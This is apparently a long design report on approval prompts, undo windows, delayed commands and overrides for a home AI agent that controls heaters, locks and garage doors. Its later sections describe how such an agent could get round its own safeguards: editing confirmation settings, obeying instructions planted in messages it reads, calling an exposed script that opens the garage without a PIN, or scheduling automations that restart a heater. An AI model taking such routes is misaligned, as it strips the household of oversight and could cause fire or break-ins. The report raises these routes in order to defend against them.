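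| When the first page opened | 45% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying a code they needed to get paid | 87% |

The experiment counted a click on either button as a response, so the figures do not show whether people chose well. People moved the mouse more slowly and less directly at the idle moments, which suggests that they were thinking more. Each person saw the message once, so the experiment could not test whether good timing keeps working. The benefit of good timing does not obviously depend on novelty, though, so it may wear off more slowly than the benefit of an unusual design.

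People ignored the fewest messages while they were waiting for something. For an agent, a similar moment comes just after an adult makes a request and is waiting for the result. If "Get the house ready for the night" will require a question, the agent should ask it right away instead of five minutes later.

When the agent proposes an action unprompted, the system could hold the question until the adult finishes a phone call or a film. Jenkins and colleagues recommend delaying only messages that can wait. A held question needs an expiry time, because a proposal to warm the bedroom at nine may make no sense at midnight. Picking up a phone is a poor sign that someone is free, since people usually pick it up to do something.

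### Matching a number instead of tapping "yes"

Many companies ask employees to approve each login on their phones. An attacker who has stolen a password can send repeated requests until the employee approves one, either by mistake or to stop the requests. This is called an MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue attack. Microsoft observed about 6,000 such attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023.

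*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of users in Microsoft's studies accept a simple request on the first try. An attacker with 10,000 stolen passwords could expect about 100 approvals from a single round of requests. Weinert counts "enter your PIN to approve" as a simple request because people can do it without knowing what they are approving. People can also speak a smart lock's PIN without knowing what they are approving.

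Microsoft's remedy is number matching, in which the login screen displays a two-digit number and the user types it into the phone app. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the owner cannot approve the request by reflex. Weinert reported that number matching, together with details of the app and location, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks" in studies at customers' organizations. Microsoft now applies it to every login alert from its Authenticator app and does not let users opt out.

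The number also ties an approval to one request. Without it, an attacker can log in just after the real user, who then sees two identical alerts and may approve both. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare and Confirm Method* (2025) calls this a concurrency attack. In a home, an adult who has just asked the agent to open the garage might likewise approve someone else's request to open it.

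Number matching is much less effective against an agent's own mistakes. If the agent misreads a message and decides to start the heater, the numbers would still match, because the request comes from the household's agent in a genuine session. To catch that error, the prompt should make the adult supply a detail of the action, for example by picking the room from a list. If the adult picks the office and the agent chose the bedroom, the system has found a mistake.

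Microsoft has also stopped sending phone alerts for suspicious logins, such as those from an unfamiliar place. The user has to open the app to find the request. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks*, this held back more than six million alerts, most of them caused by hackers. A home platform could likewise withhold the alert for an unexpected request to unlock the door at three in the morning, so that nobody approves it half asleep.

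### Spoken questions, phone alerts and buttons on the device

A spoken prompt cannot make "no" larger than "yes" or keep the important words in view, so a listener who misses the room name has to ask for it again. Anyone within earshot can answer, including a child or a voice on the television. A designer can adapt the retyping idea by requiring a particular phrase, such as "start the bedroom heater", so that a stray "yes" meant for someone else does nothing. This suggestion is an inference from the screen experiments, and people may come to recite the phrase as automatically as a PIN.

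A phone alert reaches the right person more reliably, but that person may be distracted in a supermarket when it arrives. The alert has to include the context that someone at home would already have, such as which heater it is and who is in the house. "Approve" should not appear on the lock screen, where people can tap it without opening the full message. Smartwatches have even less room for context. Microsoft does not support number matching on them and directs watch users to their phones instead.

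Pressing a button on the device proves that someone is there. Microsoft uses similar reasoning for an exception to number matching, scheduled for autumn 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). When someone signs in to a Microsoft mobile app on the phone that also runs Authenticator, a yes or no is enough, because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login.

Requiring someone to press a button on the heater has a further advantage, because an adult who walks over to press it can see the laundry. The press should count only for a request the heater is displaying at that moment. Otherwise, someone who presses the button for another reason might approve a command that has been waiting for an hour. A toddler can press the button as well as a parent, so a press is weak proof of identity, and someone who is out cannot press it at all.

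### A better prompt for the space heater

Suppose that at 9:35pm, with an adult awake at home, the agent reads a message from Sam, the family's teenager, about a cold bedroom. It proposes to start the heater. A poor prompt would be "Allow agent to run device action?", with the buttons "Allow" and "Always allow". A better one might be:

> **Start the space heater in Sam's bedroom?**
>
> It will run for two hours. Clothes or bedding close to it could catch fire.
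>
> Nobody asked for this. The agent suggested it after reading a message from Sam at 9:32pm.
>
> You can stop it at any time here or with the button on the heater.
>
> **Leave it off** (large button)
>
> Start it (plain link, which then asks which room)

The first line names the device, the room and the action. "Device action" could mean a lamp or a lock, so even an attentive reader could not judge whether to allow it. The question also now looks different from the prompts for other devices, so users are less likely to dismiss it out of habit.

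The second line states the consequence so that the adult knows what to check. "This action may be unsafe" would be shorter but apply to every prompt. The two-hour limit matters because someone might approve an hour of heating but not a whole night.

A line stating who made the request can help the adult spot a misunderstanding. Volunteers in the office experiment by Hossain and colleagues caught far more bad requests when they saw the original instruction and the agent's earlier steps. The platform should fill in this line from its own records, because a manipulated agent could write a reassuring explanation. The line names the message's sender and time but does not quote the message, because an outsider could have written something persuasive in it.

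Telling people how to stop the heater helps if they change their minds, but it may also make them more likely to approve. The prompt therefore states only that they can stop the heater, rather than "You can undo this," which would be false if the bedding had already caught fire.

The large button makes leaving the heater off the easy choice, which is reasonable because Sam can put on a sweater or ask again. Anyone who wants to start the heater must choose the room from a short list, which is hard to do reliably without reading the first line. The prompt no longer offers "Always allow" because one careless tap on it would remove every later prompt. A designer who worries mostly about laundry could instead use the link to ask the adult to press the button on the heater.

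Nobody has tested this prompt, and its parts come from experiments on different tasks. Their effects may overlap, so a designer can't estimate the prompt's total effect by adding them together.

### What a demanding prompt costs

In the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, sliding added three to four seconds to each answer even after people had learned how. A five-second wait adds up to about an hour a year at two prompts a day and 30 hours at 60 prompts a day, so these designs are practical in a household only for a few dangerous actions.

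Some designs also exclude people. Sliding needs a steady hand, retyping is hard for many people with dyslexia, and a moving highlight doesn't help blind users. The forced wait needs no dexterity and did about as well as sliding in the first experiment and the repetition test. A system could offer it as an alternative and read the prompt aloud during the wait.

Time limits also cause problems. Busse and colleagues found that 30 seconds was barely enough for people to read the first box carefully, so they removed the limit for that box. Even then, they had to exclude 504 of the 1,800 people they invited for running out of time on one of the boxes. Some of these people may have left their screens, but a heater prompt that lapses after 30 seconds would probably expire before many slower readers could respond.

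The effects of annoyance are harder to estimate. Participants widely disliked retyping, even though that design held their attention best. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which some people found Firefox's multi-step warning so complicated that they asked to use another browser. A household can similarly avoid the agent platform's prompt by starting the heater from the manufacturer's app.

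## Undo windows and delayed execution

Even a well-written prompt takes time to answer and loses its effect with repetition. A system can instead offer an undo window, a period in which someone can still cancel or reverse an action. The agent can then proceed without waiting for approval, unless someone objects.

### Holding, reversing and repairing

A system can delay a command and then run it unless someone cancels. It can also run the command immediately and restore the earlier state if someone objects. If it can't restore that state, it can run a compensating action, a new command that repairs some of the damage.

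| Mechanism | If nobody objects | If someone objects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Announced → waiting → running → done | Announced → waiting → cancelled | Closing the garage door |
| Reverse | Running → done → undo period ends | Running → done → earlier state restored | Switching off the hall light |
| Compensate | Running → done | Running → done → repair → new state | Relocking a door the agent unlocked, then checking the camera |

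Holding a command before executing it prevents the harm if someone objects in time, but it also delays every action the household wanted. Reversing a command afterward avoids that delay, but the mistake lasts until someone notices it. Compensating for a mistake limits the damage but leaves the household in a new state, possibly worse than the original.

Most connected devices act within seconds of receiving a command, so the agent's platform has to hold the command during the undo window. Before sending it, the platform should check that the reason for the command still applies. If the platform loses its connection during the wait, it should drop the command instead of sending it late. If a cancellation arrives too late, the platform needs to tell the person that the command has already run, because they may still be able to reverse it.

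An inattentive adult gets much the same result by tapping "yes" to a prompt as by ignoring a notice of a delayed command. The two designs differ most when nobody is there. An unanswered prompt can lapse and leave the heater off, but a delayed command to start the heater runs when the delay ends.

### The case for undo in interface design

Interface designers recommended undo over confirmation long before AI agents existed. Salon (2000) describes designer Jef Raskin's observation that after seeing a question such as "Do you really want to empty your trash?" a few times, people click "OK" by habit, even when they should cancel. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt asks readers whether a confirmation box has ever saved them, and reports never having seen it happen.

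Raskin's son Aza made the argument at greater length in "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo," published in *A List Apart*. He argued that louder warnings only make people hurry past them. Some games make players type a character's name before deleting it, but players then concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they want to lose the character. He preferred Gmail's design, which deleted a message at once and displayed a link to restore it. The message also stayed in the trash for anyone who noticed the mistake later.

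Raskin's article relies on examples, and experiments only partly support its argument. In a test by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, having to retype the publisher's name made people much more likely to refuse software from a fake publisher, so demanding prompts can work. But some people retyped the misspelled name and installed the software anyway, which is the kind of mistake Raskin describes.

Replacing a prompt with an undo helps only if the undo works. Gmail can restore a deleted message because it keeps a copy, but many actions leave nothing comparable to restore. Readers who commented on A List Apart's article raised this and other problems. One had accidentally deleted other people's text in a shared editor and asked who should be able to undo whose changes. Another pointed out that delaying emails would annoy people who send urgent ones, though Gmail's "Undo Send" does hold each message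 for up to 30 seconds, because Gmail can't take back a message that has arrived. A third had deleted a phone contact by mistake, with no warning and no undo, and would have settled for a warning.

Some AI coding agents apply the same idea by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the project's files, before they edit anything. The developer can restore the checkpoint if the result is bad, but that doesn't bring back an email the agent has sent. A home agent has this problem more often because most of its actions affect things that have no saved copy.

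### What the household can take back

The example household's devices differ in how much an undo would restore:

| Action | What the system can restore | What it cannot restore | Suitable handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the hall light | The light | Almost nothing | Reverse |
| Lower the thermostat | The setting | An hour or two of warmth | Reverse |
| Lock the front door | The unlocked state | Time someone spent shut out | Reverse |
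| Switch off the oven | The heat | A half-cooked meal | Hold |
| Close the garage door | The open door | An injury to someone underneath | Hold, with a warning at the door |
| Start the space heater | The "off" state | Anything that has burned | Ask first |
| Unlock the front door | The locked state | Whatever an intruder has done | Ask first, and compensate for mistakes |

Switching off the lights is fully reversible, apart from the small chance that someone trips in the dark. Turning down the heating is only partly reversible, because the setting can be restored immediately but the room takes time to warm up. This delay hardly matters to a healthy adult under a blanket, but it could matter a great deal to a newborn.

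An adult can relock a door, but that doesn't undo the entry of anyone who came in while it was unlocked. A compensating action could relock the door, check whether a contact sensor recorded it opening, and send the adult the camera footage from the period when it was unlocked. If the sensor shows that the door stayed closed, relocking it was enough. Otherwise, someone needs to search the house or call the police.

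Reversing a safe action can be dangerous. Undoing "switch off the heater" turns the heater on, and undoing "lock the front door" unlocks the door. An "undo" button on a phone could therefore unlock the house without a PIN. A system should treat each reversal as a new command, with whatever check that command normally requires.

For the bedtime request, the agent could switch off the lights and heater, lower the thermostat and lock the front door straight away. It could delay the other two actions, closing the garage after a warning at the door and turning off the oven after a few minutes. One message would list all six, with a button beside each to cancel or reverse it. Using the buttons to unlock the front door or turn the heater back on would still trigger the usual checks. The household would get one notice it could ignore instead of six prompts it had to answer.

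### Rolling back a whole routine

Undoing several commands together is harder than undoing one. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeHome, software for a home hub that treats a routine, or sequence of commands, as a single unit. Either all the required commands take effect, or SafeHome reverses the ones that have run and tells the user. In one example, a routine closes a window and then turns on the air conditioner. If the air conditioner fails, SafeHome reopens the window so that the home isn't left closed and hot.

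Something else may have changed a device since the routine used it. SafeHome therefore keeps a record of which routines have controlled each device, and in what order. When it cancels a routine, it handles each device as follows:

1. If a later routine has taken control of the device, SafeHome leaves the device alone.
2. If not, it restores the state set by the previous routine.

Suppose the agent's routine lowers the thermostat to 17 degrees and another resident's routine then sets it to 19. Undoing the agent's routine would leave the thermostat at 19. But SafeHome can infer a device's state from its own record without checking the device, so it might overwrite a change that someone made by hand.

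SafeHome cannot undo the water from a sprinkler or the noise of a test alarm. In such cases it returns the device to its earlier state, usually off, or runs a compensating action that the user has written. Ahsan and colleagues say that only a small fraction of commands are physically impossible to undo, but the fraction is larger if consequences count as well as device states. For example, SafeHome considers an unlock command fully undone when the door is locked again, regardless of what happened while it was open.

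The all-or-nothing rule can also make a home less safe. Users mark each command as "must" or "best effort", and if a "must" command fails, SafeHome reverses the whole routine. If a household marked both locking the front door and closing the garage as "must" and the garage door jammed, SafeHome would unlock the front door. The bedtime commands don't depend on each other, so each should stay in effect even if another fails. All-or-nothing is better for commands that are dangerous when half done, such as opening a window and then lighting a gas fire.

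Rollback is a last resort even in SafeHome, because people find it disruptive when devices around the home suddenly switch back. The software instead reserves the devices a routine needs, which stops two routines from interfering with each other. Otherwise, a bedtime routine might close the garage while a robotic trash can is on its way out. SafeHome's most relaxed mode was up to 23% slower than running commands with no such protection. The experiments measured how the software handled conflicts and failures, not whether residents would notice an agent's mistake and undo it.

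### Five seconds before the garage door closes

Garage doors have a legally required hold in the United States. Phone apps let people close a garage door that they can't see, so UL 325, the safety standard for door openers, was updated to require a flashing light and a sound before the door moves, according to UL Standards & Engagement. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) made the standard's latest rules on add-on controls, such as internet-connected ones, part of federal law. Closing a door unattended works like this:

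1. Someone sends the command from an app or another remote control. If the light or sounder is a separate device, the control first checks that it is connected and working.
2. The light flashes and the alarm sounds for at least five seconds.
3. Anyone who presses the wall button, a remote or the keypad during those seconds cancels the movement.
4. The door starts to close. Pressing any of the same controls now stops it.
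5. If the door meets an obstruction and reverses, the system may try once more.
6. After two attempts, it stops accepting unattended commands until someone uses an ordinary door control.

In addition to the warning, the opener must be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds, and must reopen the door if it hasn't closed fully within 30 seconds. Unattended closing isn't allowed on one-piece or swinging doors.

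Several features of the design would suit agents. The warning appears where the danger is, so it reaches a child in the garage who has no phone and doesn't know that anyone sent a command. Cancelling takes one press and no PIN, which is safe because the worst result is a door that stays open a little longer. The control must also confirm that the warning works before relying on it. A home platform could likewise refuse to start a countdown if it can't deliver the notice. The limit of two attempts stops software from retrying until it succeeds, as an agent might.

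A five-second warning protects people near the door but gives an adult closing it from work little time to reconsider. The rule also applies mainly to closing, and requires a warning before opening only if the control can't detect which way the door will move next, so it does little to prevent a burglary.

The Commission predicted that the changes were likely to reduce the chance of a door trapping a child. The protection also depends on the equipment, and DASMA (2020), the trade association for door makers, warns that not all third-party devices and apps are certified. An agent that operates the door through an uncertified relay might close it with no warning.

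### Thirty seconds before a burglar alarm calls for help

Burglar alarms use a hold followed by a compensating action. The industry standard for reducing false alarms, the Security Industry Association's *SIA CP-01-2019* (2019), a draft revision, sets the default times. If someone enters through the front door while the alarm is on, the sequence is:

| Time since the door opened | What the alarm does | What happens if someone enters the code |
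|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 seconds | Beeps (the entry delay) | The alarm turns off |
| 30 to 60 seconds | Sounds the siren but holds the signal (the abort window) | The siren stops, and no alarm signal goes out |
| 60 seconds | Sends the signal to the monitoring station | – |
| At least the next five minutes | Accepts a cancellation (the cancel window) | The system sends a second signal that cancels the first |

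The abort window lets a user stop a false alarm before the system signals the monitoring station. During the cancel window, the signal has already gone out, so the system can only send a cancellation, and the station may already have called the police. By default, the system tells the user whether it stopped the signal or sent a cancellation, so they know whether to expect a call.

An alarm system treats silence differently from most agent designs. It calls for help if nobody enters the code, because a burglar won't and a victim may be unable to. Designers should choose the default that does less harm when nobody can answer. An alarm should send the signal, and a heater beside a pile of laundry should stay off.

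The standard doesn't require an abort window for smoke, gas or carbon monoxide detectors, since half a minute can matter in a fire. An installer can switch the window off for particular sensors, but the system must not offer one setting that switches it off for all sensors. This prevents broad overrides like those "always allow" can create.

Some considered even a 30-second delay too long. Security Sales & Integration's *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control* quotes an industry official who called the delay one of the standard's two most controversial features, along with the automatic shutdown of a sensor after a single alarm. According to the magazine's *Proposed CP-01 Panel Standard Changes Endorsed by SIAC*, some dealers were reluctant to install compliant alarms because of their restrictive settings, and a later edition of the standard allowed two alarms before shutdown.

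### Whether the windows reduce false dispatches

Users have many false alarms to cancel during these windows. *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police (Sampson, 2011), estimates that 94% to 98% of US alarm calls are false. It cites a British study that attributed about half of alarm activations to user error.

The most direct evidence on CP-01 comes from one dealer in Phoenix, Arizona. SDM's *A United Voice* reports that 80 new systems that met the standard averaged 0.459 false alarms each in their first year, 38% fewer than the 0.74 average for other registered systems. The dealer also replaced the control panels of 18 customers who had many false alarms, and their average fell from 2.765 to 0.647.

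These figures probably overstate the effect of the abort window. Customers who have just had an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, and people with new systems may have had better installation or instruction. Customers also often set the alarm, left, and came back for something they had forgotten, and the dealer gave much of the credit to another CP-01 feature of the new panels, which restarted the exit countdown when this happened.

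Evidence on later cancellations is mixed. Sampson reports that alarm companies in Montgomery County, Maryland, cancelled 24% of their requests for police, but that cancellations in Memphis did not measurably change the number of false alarms police attended. In Atherton, California, the police monitor about 2,000 home alarms themselves. Dispatchers there cancelled 1,362 of 2,439 alarms (56%) before officers arrived in 2016, according to the Atherton Police Department (2017). Officers went to the other 1,077, all of which were false.

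Reaching a second person helps more consistently. Sampson reports that false calls fell by about 25% to 40% in places where alarm companies must try two phone numbers instead of one before they call the police. Someone who isn't at home may answer a cell phone and explain that the cleaner has forgotten the code.

Some cities went further and adopted "verified response", under which police don't attend a burglar alarm until someone has confirmed a break-in, usually a private guard at the scene or an operator watching video. These cities typically had about 90% fewer alarm calls. Requiring confirmation therefore removed far more false alarms than waiting for a cancellation, but police also reach real burglaries later. A designer faces the same choice with an agent's commands, and for most dangerous commands the delay is easier to accept than it is during a burglary.

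### How long the window should be

A window helps only if the notice reaches someone and that person reacts before time runs out. Suppose the time to notice a mistake is exponentially distributed, which means that someone who hasn't noticed yet is equally likely to do so in any coming second. The share of mistakes that the household catches is then

*q* × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

*T* is the length of the window, *m* is the average time to notice, and *q* is the chance that the notice reaches anyone. With an average of 60 seconds, the formula gives:

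| Window | Caught if the notice always reaches someone | Caught if it reaches someone half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 39% | 20% |
| 1 minute | 63% | 32% |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 48% |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 50% |

Extending the undo window beyond about three minutes adds little. If the notice reaches someone only half the time, doubling the window from five minutes to ten raises the catch rate by less than one percentage point. Sending the notice to a second adult, who also has a 50% chance of seeing it, would raise the rate from 50% to about 74%. Alarm companies likewise got results by trying another phone number.

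The average time to notice depends on where people are. A person in the garage might react to the light and siren in two seconds on average, in which case a five-second warning would catch 92% of mistakes. People take much longer to notice a notification on a phone in another room. Good data is hard to find. The Electronic Security Association's *Cutting False Alarms Without Cutting Safety* states that most accidental alarms are cancelled within seconds, but it gives no figures, and a siren is much harder to miss than a phone notification.

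The exponential assumption is also too simple. Some people will be looking at their phones when the notice arrives, and others won't check for a long time. Suppose half the mistakes take an average of 10 seconds to notice and the other half take 110. The overall average is still 60 seconds, but a 30-second window catches 59% of mistakes, which is more than the simple formula predicts, and a five-minute window catches 97%, which is slightly less.

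A held command also has a cost, because the household has to wait for it. If each second of waiting costs *c*, a mistake costs *L*, and a share *p* of commands are mistakes, the best window is approximately

*T* = *m* × ln(*p* × *q* × *L* / (*c* × *m*))

At this point, the disadvantage of waiting another second equals the harm it prevents. If the result is negative, the system should execute the command immediately. The formula assumes that anyone who notices a mistake cancels the command, and that a caught mistake does no harm.

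The earlier figures for dangerous actions assume that one command in 500 is a mistake and that each mistake costs an average of $500. If the notice reaches someone half the time and waiting for a heater costs the household one cent a minute, the best window is about four minutes. If waiting for the front door to unlock costs $1 a minute, because someone is standing outside in the rain, the calculated window is negative, which means any hold would cost more than it saves. The system therefore has to rely on a PIN or another check before it unlocks the door.

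The agent can often avoid this delay by giving notice early. If it plans to warm the bedroom at 9:30, it can announce this at 9:20, which gives the household ten minutes to cancel without holding up the heating. Reversible actions don't need this calculation, because an undo button doesn't make anyone wait. The button can stay available until another change to the device makes the old state out of date.

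### When a delay is dangerous

Some commands protect people, and delaying them leaves the household exposed. If the agent locks the front door because a stranger is approaching, a one-minute cancel window keeps the door unlocked for that minute, and the stranger could walk in. Like a smoke detector's alarm, a command to shut off the gas after a leak should take effect immediately.

A rough rule is to immediately run commands that add protection and delay those that remove it. The system would lock a door right away but wait before unlocking it, and turn a heater off faster than it turns one on. The rule fails when a resident running from someone needs the door to open at once, or when turning a heater off could let the pipes freeze. As with bans on agent actions, the household needs a way to act without the agent and without delay, such as a key or a keypad.

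### When nobody reads the notice

People can habituate to cancel notices as they do to prompts, and a notice requires even less of them. If the example household's agent announced all 60 of its daily actions, the notice about the heater would be among dozens about lights. Trivial actions are better listed in a history that people can open when something seems wrong, with alerts reserved for commands that someone may need to stop.

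An attacker who manipulates the agent can make the window useless by choosing a time when nobody will see the notice. The agent might also dismiss the notice if it controls the adult's phone. The platform should run the countdown and deliver the notice outside the agent's control. It should let a dangerous command lapse if nobody has seen the notice.

### Whether people check less when they can undo

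People who know they can undo an action have less reason to examine it first. This is the benefit of undo for lights, since people no longer spend time on decisions that don't matter, but it could cancel out much of the protection that undo adds for dangerous actions.

Suppose the adults catch 60% of harmful requests when a prompt is their only safeguard. The designer then adds an undo window that catches half of the harmful requests they approve. If they stay equally careful at the prompt, the two safeguards together stop 80%. If they relax and catch only 30% at the prompt, the total is 65%, barely better than the prompt alone. If they catch fewer than 20% at the prompt, the total is lower than it was without the window.

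Evidence on how much people relax when they can undo an action is indirect. The interviews by Felder and colleagues and the survey by Salerno and colleagues suggest that developers approve more readily when mistakes are reversible or contained. Neither study compared the same people with and without an undo button, so neither shows how large the effect would be in a home.

The risk is greatest when the button's label implies that it can reverse more than it can. An adult who sees "Undo" beside "Front door unlocked" may assume that unlocking the door by mistake is as harmless as switching on the hall light by mistake. The label "Lock again" describes what the button does without suggesting that it can reverse whatever happened while the door was unlocked.

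## Letting users switch a safeguard off without losing it

Some households will turn off a PIN, timer or prompt whatever the designer intends, often because it keeps getting in the way of something reasonable. The designer still decides whether the override lasts three hours or ten years, and whether the device notifies the other people in the home.

### What Google, Home Assistant and Homey allow

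A household can often opt out of the check that Google requires on locks, cameras and alarms. If a device connects through its maker's cloud, Google's current developer policies allow the maker to offer an opt-out once the user has set up a PIN or similar check. The opt-out language "must be precise and clear to the user"; Google wrote "should" in an older version. Klopfenstein (2021) told developers in *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* that Google had also written a template for the warning. The rule doesn't limit how long the opt-out lasts or require makers to tell anyone else in the home.

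If people have to set up the check before they can switch it off, a household that changes its mind already has a working PIN to go back to.

According to Home Assistant's *Google Assistant*, Google's assistant cannot open locks, garage doors or gates in a Home Assistant home until the owner sets a PIN, but it can close and lock them without one. In the forum thread *Disable pin requirement for Google Assistant 'secure devices'*, an owner complained of having no way to remove the PIN after connecting the two systems manually, although subscribers to Home Assistant's paid cloud service could remove it. That service became Home Assistant Link in December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026).

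Subscribers had a switch for each device, labelled "Disable Two Factor Authentication". The label is easy to misread because the protection is on when the switch is off. In another thread, *Google assistant, HA Covers, voice and security*, an owner described how a visiting son stood outside the garage and shouted until the speaker inside heard him and opened the door. Another user advised setting a PIN and leaving the switch off. The owner set a PIN, but the switch never appeared and the door still opened without the code. If the app had ended the PIN setup by asking the owner to test the door, the owner would have found the problem immediately.

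On Homey, another home platform, the owner turns on PIN protection, sets a four-digit code and selects the devices it covers, according to Homey's instructions. A lock added later presumably has no PIN protection until someone remembers to select it.

### Temporary or permanent

A permanent override makes sense when the user's reason for it is lasting. Someone who lives alone and whose speech the assistant often misunderstands should not have to turn off a voice PIN every morning. But many reasons are temporary, and people forget to restore the protection afterwards. Android Authority's *Upcoming Google Play update could strengthen protection against harmful apps (APK teardown)* (2024) reports that many Android users turn off Play Protect, Google's app scanner, to install an app from outside the Play Store and never turn it back on. Google was testing a pause that ended automatically after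 a day. Android Authority later found an unreleased option to pause Android's Advanced Protection for three hours.

People will pause a safeguard instead of removing it only if pausing takes little extra effort. Suppose a household needs its heater to run past the timer's limit on ten nights a year. Each extension takes ten seconds, and removing the timer for good takes a minute. Over five years, the extensions take 500 seconds, so removing the timer would save the household about seven minutes. Most people who worry at all about fire would spend those seven minutes to keep the timer. A pause does not solve the problem for the person in the home office, who would spend more than ten hours on extensions over the same period.

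A safeguard that turns itself back on can cause problems. If auto-lock comes back on while a resident is taking out the trash, it can lock them out. A PIN requirement is easier to restore without warning, because the worst result is usually an unexpected request for the PIN. For safeguards that move or shut off a device, the system should give a few minutes' notice before restoring them, or restore them after a specific event rather than at a set time. For example, a family moving furniture could turn auto-lock off until someone next locks the door by hand.

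### One device or all of them

One switch for the whole home is easy to find and understand, but it also removes protection from devices the user was not thinking about, including ones they don't own yet. In Google's rules for third-party app access, a small detail determines whether an owner's choice covers future devices. According to *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*, an owner who gives an app access to every lock also gives it access to any lock added later, but if the owner leaves out even one, the app needs new permission for each future lock. For overrides, it is safer for a new device to start with its protection on, whatever the owner chose for the old ones.

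An override can cover less than a whole device. In the key-fob example from Google's documentation, the door skips the prompt only while the fob is nearby, so the check still applies to everyone else. Owners can also choose which voice assistants control each device, as Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* describes. A household could make its garage door unavailable to Alexa but still open it through Google Assistant with a PIN. However, these options make the settings page longer, and people who can't find the narrow option will choose the broad one.

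### Telling the rest of the household

If one adult turns off the prompt that appears before the heater starts, the other adult, who still expects it, needs some way to find out. Everyone in the room can see a light on the heater, including a guest without the app. However, people stop noticing a light that is always on, so a display showing when the timer will come back on would be more useful. An indicator that the door PIN is off should be indoors, where a burglar can't read it.

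A message to the other adults reaches people who are out, but it adds to the notifications they already have to deal with. It is worth sending for the lock and the heater, while a history page is enough for the lights. However, Google says that in Google Home, only administrators and members with "Activity" access can see the history of devices such as locks and cameras.

App permissions are also harder to check than they look. Managers of a home can see and remove the permissions they have each granted in the Google Home app, but each manager's Google account page shows only their own. Someone who disconnects an app on the account page may think it has lost access to the house when it still has access through a spouse's account.

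Notices about changed settings can be dangerous in an abusive household. If someone changes a lock's settings to keep out an abusive partner, a notice could alert the abuser. But without notices, an abuser could secretly turn off a camera. Leaving out the name of whoever made the change helps little when only two people live there.

### Who may turn it off, and when

Google lets administrators and members with "Settings" access change device settings. Children's accounts don't have this access by default. The permission covers the home's automations and every device, including any added later, so a parent who wants to let a teenager extend a heater timer must also give them access to the camera settings. Separate permissions for pausing and removing a safeguard would help, and any resident should be able to turn a safeguard back on.

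An authorized user may still be acting under someone else's influence. Android prevents users from turning off Play Protect's scanning during a phone call, or during a voice or video call in popular apps, because scammers talk people into doing it (9to5Google, 2025). A home platform could likewise refuse to remove a door PIN during a call, and anyone with a genuine reason to remove it could do so after hanging up.

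### A floor that no setting can lower

Some safeguards should stay on whatever the user overrides. Google's ban on unlocking doors through Home MCP is one such safeguard for agents, since even a PIN does not lift it. A heater's tip-over switch is another, if the maker builds it into the hardware and leaves it out of the app. A permanent safeguard is easiest to justify when nobody has a legitimate reason to turn it off, and nobody needs a heater that keeps running on its side. A mandatory code for opening a garage is harder to justify, because many people have a reason to open their own garage without reciting one.

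A software floor also depends on the device being correctly identified to the platform. The owner in the garage thread considered hiding the door from Google and exposing a script called "Make me a ham sandwich" that would open it, so that the phrase would act as a password. This would also bypass the PIN, because the door would no longer be listed with Google as a garage door. Google can remove a maker's integration for mislabelling a device, such as presenting a space heater as a dimmable light, but it has less control over what people build for their own homes.

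### Why an agent must not change its own prompts

An agent that can edit its confirmation settings can bypass any prompt, even without malicious intent. It might take "stop bothering me" as an instruction to turn off all prompts, or treat a PIN as an obstacle to finishing a task. An outsider could also plant an instruction to turn off prompts in a message that the agent reads.

Asking the user before turning off a safeguard is not enough protection, because "Turn off confirmations for the heater?" is itself a prompt, and one careless yes removes all later confirmations for the heater. The agent should be able to suggest the change and open the settings page, but a person should make the change there after proving their identity. The agent can safely be allowed to turn most prompts back on.

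Home Assistant's built-in interface for AI models allows no administrative tasks, and other AI interfaces, which have separate addresses, require an administrator's access token. An owner who signs in as an administrator can still give an agent much broader access. Home Assistant also labels any tool as potentially destructive unless its developer declares otherwise. This is a sensible default, but the label only helps the AI decide when to use the tool and does not block its use.

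Designers also have to close indirect routes around a safeguard. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that an AI model can directly call any script the owner exposes to it as a tool. If the owner exposed the "ham sandwich" script, the agent could open the garage without a PIN. An app connected to Google Home can create automations for the devices it has permission to use, so an agent with that access could schedule the heater to restart every two hours. Google's policies forbid apps from bypassing its safety checks, "whether accidental or purposeful", which gives Google grounds to remove such an app. The platform still needs to check each automation against the same rules as a direct command.

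### Making "always allow" expire or narrow

"Always allow" records what someone wanted when they chose it, often while they were busy with something else. The agent, the devices and the household may all change afterwards. On Android, Google may reset the permissions of apps that a person hasn't opened for three months, except apps the phone needs for normal operation, and users can exempt individual apps.

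The same rule would do little for a home agent, because the household uses the agent every day. If the agent controls the lights every night, its permission to "control devices" would also stay active for the heater, even if the agent had never used the heater. The system should therefore track use separately for each device and action. After a month, it could keep the permission for the lights and remove any permissions the agent hasn't used.

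Dangerous permissions should expire even if the agent is still using them, but each renewal is another prompt. A household with 12 permissions that each last 90 days would get about one renewal request a week, and would soon approve them by habit. If only the three most dangerous expire, it gets about one a month. The renewal can also show what the agent did with the permission, such as "Started the bedroom heater 14 times, twice after midnight", to help the adult decide whether to renew it.

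### Extending a heater timer for one cold night

On a freezing January night, the example household's boiler fails. One adult plans to sit up in the bedroom with a sick child from 9pm to 6am, staying awake as the space heater's instructions require. The heater's two-hour timer would shut it off four times before morning.

Turning the timer off in the app would solve tonight's problem and leave the heater without a timer for the rest of its life. A better override would look like this:

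| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until 6am, with a chime at 5:50 | The need ends in the morning |
| Scope | The two-hour timer on this heater | The tip-over switch and overheating cutoff keep working |
| Substitute check | A chime after 30 minutes without movement, then shutoff if nobody presses the button | The adult may fall asleep |
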